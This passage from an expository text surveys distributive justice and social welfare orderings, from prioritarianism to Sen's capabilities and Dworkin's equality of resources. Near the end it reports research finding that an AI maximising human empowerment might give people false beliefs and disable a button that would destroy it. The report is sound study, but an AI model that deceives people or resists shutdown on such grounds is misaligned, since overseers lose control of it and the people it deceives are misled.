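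These conditions allow g to be a straight line, which gives utilitarianism, or convex, which favours the better off. The Pigou-Dalton principle rules out both. It makes (6, 14) better than (4, 16), so g must rise more between 4 and 6 than between 14 and 16. The same reasoning applies to every transfer that narrows a gap, so g must be strictly concave. Leximin satisfies all these conditions except continuity, and the generalized Gini rules satisfy all except separability.

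Adler defends the Pigou-Dalton principle by comparing people's claims. In a choice between (4, 16) and (6, 14), each person has a claim to the outcome in which they do better, and each has 2 units of utility at stake. If a person's level of utility affects the strength of their claim at all, the worse-off person's claim must be stronger. A utilitarian can deny that it does, since utility already measures how much each person benefits. The argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who already feels that the two claims are unequal.

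### How the scale restricts the function

There are infinitely many concave functions, and the invariance requirement reduces the choice. Suppose that all utilities are positive and share a ratio scale. Doubling everyone's utility must then leave the ranking unchanged, so adding up g(2u) must rank lists in the same way as adding up g(u). This is possible only if

g(2u) = A + B·g(u)

for some constants A and B, with B positive. Whenever we double both ends of an interval, the increase in g over that interval is therefore multiplied by B.

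| Function | Increase from 1 to 2 | Increase from 2 to 4 | Increase from 4 to 8 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √u | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| log₂ u | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1/u | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The same pattern must hold for any other multiple. Only power functions and the logarithm have this property, and they give the Atkinson orderings.

Now suppose that the unit of utility is fixed but its zero is arbitrary, so that we may add the same number to everyone's utility. The increase in g from 5 to 6 must then be a fixed multiple of the increase from 4 to 5, and so on along the whole scale. If the multiple is 1, g is a straight line. If it is less than 1, as the Pigou-Dalton principle requires, g is an exponential,

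g(u) = −e^(−λu),

where λ is a positive number and a larger λ gives more priority to the worse off. Economists call these the Kolm-Pollak orderings, after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. Much of this analysis goes back to Blackorby and Donaldson (1982), in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*.

Cardinal full comparability allows the same constant to be added to everyone's welfare and everyone's welfare to be multiplied by the same positive number. Adding a constant can change the ranking if the planner sums any power of welfare except the first, and multiplying can change it if the planner sums an exponential. Only a linear function always preserves the ranking, so a planner with full comparability who accepts continuity and separability has to use the plain sum of welfare. Prioritarians therefore need more information about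 welfare than utilitarians do.

### The equally-distributed equivalent

Anthony Atkinson introduced his formula in 1970 to measure income inequality. Applied to utility, it is

g(u) = u^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

with g(u) = log u when γ is 1. The parameter γ is 0 or more, and a higher γ means more aversion to inequality.

The *equally-distributed equivalent* of a list of utilities is the level that would be exactly as good as the list if everyone had it. To find it for (4, 16) when γ is 1/2, we average the square roots, which gives 3, and square the result, which gives 9. The mean is 10, so the planner would give up to 10% of total utility to achieve equality. The equivalent of (9, 9) is 9 whatever γ is, so the two lists tie when γ is 1/2, and their ranking reverses as γ passes that value.

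| γ | Equivalent of (4, 16) | Better list | Weight of a small gain at 4 relative to one at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 10 | (4, 16) | 1 |
| 1/2 | 9 | tie | 2 |
| 1 (product) | 8 | (9, 9) | 4 |
| 2 | 6.4 | (9, 9) | 16 |
| 5 | 4.75 | (9, 9) | 1,024 |

As γ increases without limit, the equivalent approaches the lowest utility, and the ranking approaches leximin. For any two lists, a high enough γ ranks them as leximin does, but no single γ does so for all pairs. An Atkinson ordering favours the earlier policy, which raises one person from 1 to 2 and lowers a thousand others from 100 to 3, only if γ is above about 7.3.

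### How much priority

Information about welfare doesn't determine γ, but the planner can fix it with a single judgement. If the planner considers (4, 16) exactly as good as 8 for each person, γ must be 1. However, that value then determines every other choice, including some the planner might have made differently.

In Nagel's choice, the square root and the logarithm both favour the suburb, and an Atkinson ordering favours the city only if γ is above about 1.9. Suppose two people have 10 each, and one falls to 5. To make up for this, the other must rise to 15 under the sum, to 16.7 when γ is 1/2, and to 20 when γ is 1. When γ is 2, no rise is enough, so (10, 10) ranks above (5, 1,000,000). Someone who sides with the ill child on Parfit's numbers must therefore accept something close to this. A prioritarian can reply that the numbers were only meant to illustrate a structure, but then we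 need some other way to decide how much priority to give the worse off.

The exponential rules have a similar problem, which persists even when people are very well off. If λ is 0.1 and two people have 1,000 each, no gain for one of them can make up for a loss of 7 for the other.

### Lives below zero

The Atkinson orderings also need a zero point for utility. Population ethicists often place it at a neutral life, neither worth living nor worth not living. A life filled with suffering then has negative utility. In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) argues that the Atkinson orderings cannot deal with such lives. When γ is 1/2, g is undefined for them, because negative numbers have no real square root. When γ is 3, g is higher at −2 than at −1, which implies that the planner should make miserable people more miserable. When γ is 2/3, g is three times the cube root, and (−8, −1) ranks above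 (−4.5, −4.5), which gives priority to the better off.

Applying the rule only when everyone's life is worth living doesn't help much, because a planner who maximises the expected score would have to be certain that nobody's life could fall below zero under any policy.

Nor can we solve the problem by choosing a different concave function. Brown (2007), in *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, showed that no prioritarian ordering is compatible with a shared ratio scale when utilities can be negative as well as positive. Nebel gives a short proof with four people, which goes like this in numbers:

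1. Start with everyone at 0. If one person gains 1 and another loses 1, this makes things worse by the Pigou-Dalton principle. If the other person loses nothing, it makes things better. By continuity, some loss in between exactly cancels the gain. Suppose it is 0.8, so that (1, −0.8, 0, 0) ties with (0, 0, 0, 0).
2. Doubling all the utilities must preserve the tie, so (2, −1.6, 0, 0) also ties with (0, 0, 0, 0).
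3. Transferring 1 from the first person to the third, and 0.8 from the fourth to the second, gives (1, −0.8, 1, −0.8). Both transfers narrow a gap, so this list is better than (0, 0, 0, 0).
4. But it contains the change from step 1 twice. By separability and anonymity, the second copy also makes no difference, so the list must tie with (0, 0, 0, 0).

One response is to accept a weaker form of priority, for example by adding up utilities but counting negative ones double. Moving 2 units from someone at 16 to someone at −4 would then be an improvement, while moving them to someone at 4 would make no difference. According to Blackorby and colleagues, rules that add up utilities with some extra weight on negative ones are the only rules in their family of power functions that are never averse to equality on either side of zero. But a planner who uses such a rule gives no priority to a person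 with 1 over a person with 100.

We could also move the zero down to the worst possible life, so that nobody falls below it. Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life, since longer or more intense suffering could always make a life worse. Moving the zero also has an odd effect when the population can vary. If γ is less than 1, every life adds to the total, so enough lives barely better than the worst possible one would outweigh any given number of excellent lives.

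A third approach sets the zero at the lowest utility in any available outcome. But then, as with the Nash product, adding an outcome can reverse the ranking of two others. Nebel shows that this can happen even when the new outcome is worse for everyone.

The exponential rules avoid these problems, because they work for negative utilities and need no zero. Their weakness is that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number can reverse a ranking. With λ at 0.05, (4, 16) ranks above (9, 9), but (90, 90) ranks above (40, 160). Adler rejects them for this reason. Nebel replies that λ has a unit, like a speed limit. If we merely switch to a unit of utility a tenth the size, the utility numbers grow tenfold, but λ becomes 0.005 and the ranking stays the same.

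### Priority under risk

Under risk, a prioritarian, like a planner who uses the Nash product, must choose whether to score people's utilities in each possible outcome or their expected utilities. Suppose a prioritarian planner adds square roots and can either give two people 9.5 each for certain or toss a coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected score of the outcome | Score of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
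| Coin toss | (4, 16) | (16, 4) | 6 | 6.32 |
| Certainty | (9.5, 9.5) | (9.5, 9.5) | 6.16 | 6.16 |

If the planner scores each outcome and then averages the scores, she chooses certainty, even though the toss gives each person an expected utility of 10 and is therefore the better prospect for both. If she instead applies the square root to expected utilities, she chooses the toss, but she knows she will consider the result worse than (9.5, 9.5) however the coin lands.

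Every rule that treats people alike and ranks (9.5, 9.5) above (4, 16) creates this conflict, including leximin. Prioritarians who score outcomes face a further objection. Suppose the coin instead gives both people 4 or both people 16. The expected score is still 6, so these prioritarians choose the certain 9.5 each, even though the gamble creates no inequality. They would refuse the gamble even if only one person existed. An egalitarian who subtracts inequality from total utility would accept it, because the expected total is 20 instead of 19. The two views that Parfit separated therefore lead to different choices, and the egalitarian's seems easier to defend to the people affected.

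Blackorby and colleagues suggest that scoring outcomes may be ethically more basic, because an expected utility is not anyone's actual well-being. The planner then has to override people's shared interest in a prospect. Another reply is that expected utility may not measure how good a gamble is for a person. If a gamble's value is instead the expected square root of utility, a certain 9.5 is better for each person than an even chance of 4 or 16, and the conflict disappears. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Harsanyi's theorem then becomes an argument for prioritarianism. But this works only if the right degree of caution about one person's gambles matches the right degree of priority for the worse off, and it isn't obvious why it should.

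D'Aspremont and Gevers report a compromise from 1997 that averages the two kinds of evaluation. Averaging makes both problems less frequent but does not eliminate either. The coin toss in the table then scores about 6.16. If the certain utility is 9.9 instead of 9.5, the planner chooses certainty, although the toss is better for both people. If it is 9.1, she chooses the toss, although she knows the outcome will be worse.

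### Priority that depends on how well off people are

Because the Atkinson orderings depend only on the ratios between incomes, they can't treat poverty as a special concern. A planner who prefers incomes of ($2, $3, $5) to ($1, $5, $10), perhaps because nobody can live on $1, must also prefer the first list when all the figures are in millions.

Sakamoto argues that the usual invariance requirement has this effect because it treats a real change in incomes like a change of currency. At 100 yen to the dollar, incomes of ($1, $5) and (¥100, ¥500) are the same, but a planner who ignored the currency would conclude from the Pareto principle that the second pair was better. Sakamoto therefore specifies the unit and the zero as part of the rule.

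For example, suppose a rule adds total income to ten times the income that each person has up to a poverty line of $3. It gives ($2, $3, $5) a score of 10 + 80 = 90 and ($1, $5, $10) a score of 16 + 70 = 86. The millionaires are all above the line, so the distribution with the larger total ranks higher, which reverses the ranking. A planner who works in yen gets the same rankings with a line of ¥300. Sakamoto characterises a broad family of such rules, which pass utilities through a function like this one and also weight people by rank. They can therefore respond to both poverty and relative inequality.

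Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, let the degree of inequality aversion depend on how well off society is as a whole. Their main example is triage, deciding which patients to treat first. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a crisis many guidelines aim to save the most lives. This was the explicit aim of New York State's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in an influenza pandemic.

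A rule that switches between maximising the average and maximising the minimum at a simple welfare threshold can be inconsistent. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 0.3 and 0.4, and the only ventilator would double either patient's chance. Giving it to the stronger patient produces (0.3, 0.8), and giving it to the weaker one produces (0.6, 0.4). The planner maximises the average when social welfare is below 0.5, and the minimum otherwise. If she maximises the average, she treats the stronger patient and welfare is 0.55, so she should have used the minimum. If she maximises the minimum, she treats the weaker patient and welfare is 0.4, so she should have used the average.

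Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that determines the rule to equal the level that the rule produces. In a simple version for utilities between 0 and 1, social welfare v is the solution of

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum.

The higher v is, the more weight the worst-off person gets. Solving for v gives average / (1 + average − minimum).

| Survival chances | Treat the stronger patient | Treat the weaker patient | Better choice |
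|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.440 | 0.455 | Weaker |
| 0.15 and 0.2 | 0.244 | 0.238 | Stronger |

The second row halves all the chances, and the ranking changes. No Atkinson ordering could produce this change, because halving everyone's utility leaves its ranking the same. Echenique and colleagues derive their family from a weaker condition: if society prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one, it must still prefer the unequal one when everyone's utility shrinks in the same proportion.

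Triage is weaker evidence for this condition than it first appears. When there are too few ventilators for all the weakest patients, some go untreated whatever the planner does, so the minimum is the same under every policy. Even a planner who gave fixed weights to the average and the minimum would then treat the stronger patients. Only cases like the two-patient one, where the ventilator could help whoever is worst off, require aversion to inequality to vary.

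There are also reasons to think aversion should vary in the opposite direction. The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested that inequality matters more when people are badly off, and Echenique and colleagues characterise rules that give the worst off more weight as welfare falls. Their example is governments that responded to crises by moving education spending towards vulnerable students.

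## Primary goods and capabilities in place of utility

Utilitarians, prioritarians and defenders of leximin disagree about how to combine people's utilities, but they all rank outcomes by utilities alone. Sen named this assumption welfarism and came to reject it in the late 1970s. According to *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (Gilardone 2011), he had earlier sought a compromise between Bentham and Rawls that would use both levels and gains of utility. But Sen (1979) argued in *Equality of What?* that no mixture of levels and gains is enough, because both leave out morally relevant facts, however accurately we measure utility.

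### Equal utilities in different circumstances

In a case adapted from Sen, the utilities are (4, 16) in outcome x because the first person is hungry and the second has plenty of food. In y, the government has given some of the second person's food to the first, and the utilities are (9, 9). In z, the food is not redistributed, but the first person is a sadist who is allowed to torture the second, and the utilities are again (9, 9). A welfarist must rank y and z equally, so a welfarist who thinks redistributing the food improves on x must say the same about permitting torture.

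Rawls had objected to utilitarianism on similar grounds. If people enjoy seeing others have fewer liberties, a utilitarian must count that enjoyment like any other, while Rawls gave it no weight because it depends on a wrong. Sen points out that rejecting welfarism requires only the much weaker view that pleasure in another person's deprivation counts for less than equally intense pleasure in food or leisure.

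A welfarist can answer some of these cases by letting utility measure everything that makes a life good, as Blackorby and colleagues do. Torture would then lower a person's utility by more than the pain alone. But this doesn't help with claims that aren't about well-being. Sen gives the example of a woman who demands the same pay as the men doing the same work. Her reason is that the work is the same, and it would still apply if her life were already going better than theirs.

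Rejecting welfarism can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose a planner ranks y above z because z involves torture, and small changes in utility don't reverse the ranking. Then y still ranks above z if we lower both utilities in y to 8.99. But now both people have more utility in z, so the planner has violated weak Pareto. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell published a general result of this kind in 2001, and Pattanaik and Xu (2008) derive it from a broader theorem in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*. Sen was willing to accept this consequence, having argued since 1970 that respect for liberty can require giving up the Pareto principle. In this case the violation seems minor, since the first person's utility in z comes from torturing someone.

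### Contentment and expensive tastes

Utility can also mislead a planner who cares only about people's needs. In an earlier example, two people share an income of 100. The first person's utility is the square root of their income, and the second gets half as much utility from any income because of an illness, or a disability in Sen's version. The table shows how much income the second person receives in this case and in two variations. In one, a cheerful temperament adds 5 to the disabled person's utility at every income. In the other, the second person is healthy but needs champagne to get the pleasure that others get from beer.

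| Rule | Disabled | Disabled and cheerful | Healthy with expensive tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Leximin applied to utilities | 80 | 36 | 80 |
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal ability to get around and buy other things | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Leximin gives the champagne drinker as much as the disabled person, because their utilities are the same at every income. It also gives the disabled person 44 less if they are cheerful. Sen imagines someone who is happy because their heart leaps at every rainbow, or because their religion promises a reward after death, but who still can't get around. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want little, so a planner who judges need by satisfaction may conclude that they need little.

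This objection applies to utility defined as pleasure or satisfied desire. On a broader measure of well-being, the cheerful person can still count as badly off because she can't leave the house. But the planner then has to decide how much mobility matters compared with good spirits, and people's feelings don't determine the answer.

### Rawls's primary goods

The third row of the table follows from Rawls's theory if income is the only thing to divide. Rawls compared people by their *social primary goods*, which he presumed every rational person wants, whatever else they want. These goods are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect.

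Rawls did not add all of these together. His first principle gives everyone an equal right to the most extensive basic liberties that are compatible with the same liberties for others. It has priority, so a society may not trade these liberties for economic gains. Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, explains that the idea of making the worst-off position as good as possible applies to the remaining goods, with income and wealth as a rough proxy for them. This is the difference principle, and it compares social positions under different institutions. Suppose the index of these goods is as follows:

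| Institutions | Unskilled workers | Skilled workers | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Market with high transfers | 14 | 20 | 40 |
| Market with low transfers | 12 | 28 | 90 |

The difference principle selects the market with high transfers. Its inequality is acceptable because unskilled workers get more than they would under equal shares, perhaps because higher pay encourages people to train. If another arrangement gave unskilled workers 16 but denied them the vote, the priority of liberty would exclude it.

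Rawls deliberately left satisfaction out because citizens of a free society disagree about what makes a life good, and he thought the state should not take sides. But whatever they value, they need roughly the same rights, opportunities and income to pursue it, so they can agree to base their claims on these. If one religion requires pilgrimages and cathedrals while another requires only quiet prayer, a state that tried to meet both groups' religious needs equally would have to spend far more on the first, and Rawls expected bitter conflict as a result.

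He therefore held people responsible for their ends, because they know roughly what share of primary goods they can expect and can adjust their aims to it. The champagne drinker gets no extra income, and neither does Robbins's visitor who claims ten times the satisfaction of someone from a lower caste. Rawls argued that people can revise their aims over time even if they didn't choose them, and that we shouldn't treat their desires as things that simply happen to them. This is convincing for a taste for champagne, but less so for a phobia that makes ordinary travel impossible without an expensive car.

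Rawls's approach is not at all convincing for disability, because the difference principle gives a person neither more nor less for being disabled. Rawls said that such hard cases can distract our moral perception by arousing pity. Sen replied that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He added that the problem is not confined to a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and body size. He called Rawls's approach "fetishism" because it values goods themselves instead of what they do for people.

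### Functionings and capabilities

Sen's alternative lies between goods and satisfaction. A bicycle is a good, the pleasure of riding it is a mental state, and the ability to get around lies between the two. A bicycle gives that ability to someone who can ride it but not to someone who can't use her legs. A *functioning* is something a person manages to be or do, such as being well nourished, getting around or taking part in community life. A person's *capability set* contains all the combinations of functionings she could achieve.

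Suppose a wheelchair and accessible transport cost the disabled person 40, while the other person gets around for free. If each has 50, the other person can get around and spend 50 on other things. The disabled person can get around and spend 10, or stay at home and spend 50. If the planner gives her 70 and the other person 30, as in the last row of the earlier table, both can get around and spend 30. Her temperament doesn't affect this division, and expensive tastes don't justify a larger share.

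The capability set matters because people may not use all their opportunities. Someone who fasts and someone who has no food may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could eat. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) follows the account of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who describes capabilities as freedoms that people "may or may not exercise".

The goods a person needs for a given capability also depend on where they live. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that Sen often cites Adam Smith on how a country's wealth and customs affect which goods count as necessities. Taking part in community life may require only decent clothes in one society and a phone and a car in another.

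Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason
- affiliation with others
- living with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

A just society has to bring everyone up to a threshold in each central capability. According to *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), the list of central capabilities can grow, but removing any of them would violate human dignity. Having plenty of one capability therefore doesn't make up for lacking another. This protects people from bad trade-offs, but a government that can't afford to meet every threshold needs a further way to choose between them.

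Sen accepted lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose, but he refused to fix one for all purposes. A study of famine and a study of disability in a rich country need different lists. He thought the people concerned should settle the contents and weights through public discussion, not leave them to theorists. He had already written in 1979 that the weights must depend on a society's culture.

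Replacing utility with capabilities doesn't settle how to combine people's positions. Sen noted that a planner could apply leximin to an index of basic capabilities or add up people's gains on it, though the planner would need the index first.

### The index problem

Two principles for comparing how well off people are both seem obvious, but they are incompatible when two people disagree about what matters. The first, called *dominance*, is that a person who has more of every functioning than another is better off, and we can tell this without weighting the functionings. The second is that when we compare two situations for the same person, we should respect her own view of what matters.

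Suppose the functionings are mobility and education, in that order. Kim gives mobility three times the weight of education, so (8, 2) is worth 3·8 + 2 = 26 to her. Lee gives education three times the weight of mobility.

| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| Kim with (8, 2) is better off than Kim with (2, 8) | Kim's weights: 26 against 14 |
| Kim with (2, 8) is better off than Lee with (1, 7) | Dominance |
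| Lee with (1, 7) is better off than Lee with (9, 3) | Lee's weights: 22 against 18 |
| Lee with (9, 3) is better off than Kim with (8, 2) | Dominance |

The last line leads back to the first, so Kim with (8, 2) would be better off than herself.

Pattanaik and Xu prove that no transitive and continuous ranking can avoid this conflict. Whenever two people rank a pair of bundles in opposite orders, we can slightly raise the bundle that Lee likes less and slightly lower the one she likes more. If the changes are small enough, Lee's preference stays the same, and dominance then makes the ranking cyclic.

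A planner who uses one index for everyone can make everyone worse off by their own standards. Suppose Kim has (8, 2) and Lee has (1, 7) in outcome A, while Kim has (2, 8) and Lee has (9, 3) in outcome B. Both prefer A. But B contains the same two bundles with one more unit of everything, held by the opposite people. If the planner treats people alike, B therefore ranks higher under any positive weights, whether she ranks outcomes by the sum of the index values, the minimum or leximin. Swapping the bundles in B would solve the problem, but people can't exchange their mobility for someone else's education.

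Sen proposed an *intersection approach*, which ranks one bundle above another only if every reasonable weighting does, and otherwise leaves them unranked. This reduces the number of controversial verdicts. But every weighting ranks (2, 8) above (1, 7) and (9, 3) above (8, 2), so every weighting still puts B first. *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (Brun and Tungodden, 2004) shows that the intersection approach doesn't resolve the conflict between an index and the Pareto principle.

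Another way to avoid the problem is to give up continuity by ranking one good above all others. Rawls ranks the basic liberties this way, but the problem remains for the index of the other goods. In *Liberal Resourcism*, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013) find it implausible to rank health above money in this way, because the slightest improvement in health would then outweigh any financial loss.

They would rather give up dominance between people. In their example, one person has 100 oranges and 1 apple but cares almost only about apples. Another has 99 oranges and no apples, and cares almost only about oranges. The first has more of both fruits, but hardly anyone who respects their tastes would call her better off.

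Tungodden and Vallentyne replace dominance with comparisons between people whose preferences have the same structure, even if different goods occupy the same places in it. Kim's and Lee's preferences are mirror images, so Kim with (8, 2) is as well off as Lee with (2, 8). Likewise, Kim with (2, 8) is as well off as Lee with (8, 2), and therefore worse off than Lee with (1, 7), although Kim has more of both functionings. The method is consistent, but it can't compare people whose preferences don't match in this way, and Tungodden and Vallentyne concede that most people's may not. Other orderings of resource shares also respect preferences and compare more people, but they require stronger assumptions about fairness.

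The remaining option is to keep a common index and overrule people's own weights. This is easier to defend when a government sets a minimum standard of health or education than when it claims to measure how well people's lives are going.

### One index and its weights

The United Nations' Human Development Index is the best-known measure inspired by the capability approach. It covers health, education and income, and countries increasingly use it to decide where to send aid, according to Tungodden and Vallentyne. Since 2010, the index has been the cube root of the product of three scores between 0 and 1, so each dimension has equal weight. The health score rises evenly from 0 at a life expectancy of 20 years to 1 at 85. The education score averages adults' years of schooling and the years children can expect. The income score rises with the logarithm of national income per person, from 0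 at $100 to 1 at $75,000.

Equal weights imply particular trade-offs, even though they sound neutral. In a country with a life expectancy of 59 and an annual income of about $5,300 per person, a one-year fall in life expectancy leaves the index unchanged if annual income rises by about $585 per person. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an income of $50,000, the rise would have to be about $5,550. The index therefore values a year of life at more than nine times as much money in the rich country, which few people would accept if someone proposed it openly.

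It also measures what people achieve on average rather than what each person is free to achieve, so a country can score well even if its disabled citizens can't leave their homes.

### Human capability as an objective for AI

Some AI researchers want systems to expand what people can do without having to guess what those people want. Many of them use *empowerment*, which measures how strongly a person's actions influence what happens later. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a language model to complete code only as far as another model can predict it, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong baseline. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31% more often. These results are good evidence that the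 assistant is useful, but predictable code is a narrow proxy for human capability.

With several people, the designer also has to decide whose capabilities count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise a user's empowerment in simulated grids. The assistant moved boxes that could block the user and a bystander on the way to their own goals. In 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. The objective gave the bystander's empowerment no weight, positive or negative.

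Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give everyone weight. They take inspiration from Sen and developed the idea from a 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. For each goal that a person might have, the AI estimates the probability C that the person would attain it, with a discount for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

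I = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …),

where ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain results is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, is worth 0 bits, because the person can attain each result with a probability of only 1/2.

The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

where ξ is positive and a higher ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from separability, anonymity, the Pigou-Dalton principle and a few other axioms. One of these requires the ranking to stay the same if every C is multiplied by the same factor below 1, as happens when all goals are delayed by the same amount of time. This subtracts the same number of bits from each person, and a ranking that ignores such shifts has to be one of the exponential Kolm-Pollak rules.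 If we measure power by the effective number of attainable goals, 2^I, instead of in bits, the formula becomes an Atkinson ordering with γ = 1 + ξ.

The priority is strong. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit to 0 and so loses their last choice. With ξ = 1, no gain for one other person with 1 bit can make up for this loss, but two such people rising to 2 bits each can. With ξ = 3, even unlimited gains for seven such people are not enough.

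The AI needs only a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them, not information about what people actually want. But the list then determines the weights. Suppose one person can't leave home but can choose among 16 shirts, and another has a single shirt but can go out or stay in. If the list distinguishes every combination of shirt and place, the first person has 4 bits and the second has 1. If it leaves out shirts, the first has 0 and the second still has 1. Sen's index problem therefore becomes a decision about how finely to describe the world. Heitzig and Potham include the level of detail and the choice of goals among the things that could go wrong, and suggest that an AI could also learn which goals people really have.

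Their analysis of simple situations predicts that such an AI would ask for confirmation before irreversible actions and usually divide resources equally. It might also give people false beliefs about each other when this would help them attain their goals. It would often let people pause it, but for most parameter values it would disable a button that destroys it. In their model, being able to destroy the AI adds to a person's power because it is one more goal the person can attain, but permanently losing the AI's help would reduce that power by more. Someone who thinks people should always be able to shut down an AI would have to give that ability far more weight than a single goal receives, or protect it separately, as Rawls protects the basic liberties.

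## Fair shares of resources as the basis for ranking

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a theory called *equality of resources*. Like Rawls, he held people responsible for their tastes and aims, but he also wanted to compensate them for bad luck in their circumstances, such as a disability or a lack of marketable talent, which Rawls did not. The theory doesn't compare different people's utility.

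Dworkin imagines people shipwrecked on a desert island. Each gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for the island's land, trees and animals. Anyone could have bought what someone else bought, so nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Dworkin calls this the *envy test*. Someone who craves a scarce food has to outbid everyone else who wants it, and so gets less of other things, but this gives them no grounds for complaint.

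The division may stop passing the test once lightning destroys one person's crops. Dworkin calls this *brute luck*, while losing a bet is *option luck*, because the loser could have declined the bet. If everyone can insure against lightning on the same terms, going without cover is also a choice. But as Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) explains, nobody sells insurance against a disability to a person born with it, because there is no longer any risk to insure. Dworkin therefore asks what cover people would have bought if they hadn't known whether they were disabled. If one person in 100 is born unable to work and people would have paid 200 a year for cover, an annual tax of 200 on everyone can provide 20,000 a year to each person unable to work.

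Dworkin treats low earning power in the same way. He rejects auctioning people's labour along with the land because he thinks this would enslave the talented, who would have to pay a high price for their own time. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this, arguing that departing from the envy test leaves the untalented with an unjustified disadvantage. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, by Williams and Otsuka, Williams defends hypothetical insurance because it may limit how much the better off have to pay. People who didn't know their talents would not buy insurance with premiums that would ruin them if they turned out to be talented.

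Economists who measure unequal opportunity draw a similar distinction between circumstances and choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, one method compares the average outcomes of groups with different social or racial backgrounds and treats differences due to effort as fair.

An auction selects a fair division but doesn't rank the other possible divisions. A planner who inherits an unequal division and can only adjust a few taxes has to choose between imperfect outcomes. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2011), in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, construct complete rankings for such planners, using only what people hold and which bundles they prefer.

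### What independence leaves out

Arrow's theorem seems to rule out such a ranking, and economists usually conclude that the planner needs to compare utilities. Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, argues that they interpret "informational basis" too narrowly. Independence of irrelevant alternatives also removes information, because it prevents the planner from considering how people rank anything other than the two outcomes being compared.

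In his example, two goods can be divided in two ways:

| | Division P | Division Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's bundle | (4, 6) | (5, 7) |
| Brian's bundle | (7, 5) | (6, 4) |
| Ann's utility | 20 | 24 |
| Brian's utility | 24 | 20 |

Q swaps Ann's and Brian's utilities in P, so a planner who treats people alike and judges only by these utilities must rank P and Q equally. But suppose Ann and Brian both value a unit of the second good three times as much as a unit of the first. Then each finds the two bundles in P equally good, because 4 + 3·6 and 7 + 3·5 are both 22, so neither envies the other. In Q, both prefer Ann's bundle, so Brian envies Ann. If they both value the first good three times as much instead, there is no envy in Q, but Ann envies Brian in P. The utilities in the table are compatible with both cases, so the planner can't tell which division is free of envy without knowing how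 Ann and Brian rank other bundles.

The planner needs only a little more information. A person's *indifference curve* through a bundle is the set of all bundles they find exactly as good as that one. In 1979 the economist Elisha Pazner proposed replacing Arrow's condition with a weaker one, now called *unchanged-contour independence*. It allows the ranking of two allocations to depend on each person's indifference curves through the bundles they hold in those allocations, but not on the rest of their preferences. Relative utilitarianism, by contrast, lets the ranking depend on each person's best and worst outcomes, even when those outcomes are not among the ones being compared.

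### The egalitarian-equivalent ordering

One of Fleurbaey and Maniquet's rules, which builds on work by Pazner and David Schmeidler, satisfies this condition. It takes the total stock of goods, Ω, as a reference bundle. For each person i with bundle zᵢ, the planner finds the fraction λᵢ for which

person i finds zᵢ exactly as good as λᵢΩ.

The planner then ranks allocations by applying leximin to these fractions.

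Suppose the stock is 12 loaves of bread and 12 jugs of water. Ann would always swap one loaf for two jugs, and Brian would always swap one jug for two loaves. If we count a jug as 1 and a loaf as 2 for Ann, the whole stock is worth 36 to her. A bundle of 12 loaves and 4 jugs is worth 28, so she finds it as good as 28/36 of the stock, or about 9.3 loaves and 9.3 jugs. The bundles below list loaves first.

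| Allocation | Ann | Brian | Ann's fraction | Brian's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets their favourite good | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Equal split | (6, 6) | (6, 6) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ann gets more | (12, 4) | (0, 8) | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The rule ranks all of these allocations without using any information about how much Ann and Brian enjoy their food. If we multiplied all of Brian's utilities by 100, the value of his bundle and the value of the stock would both be 100 times as large, so his fraction would stay the same.

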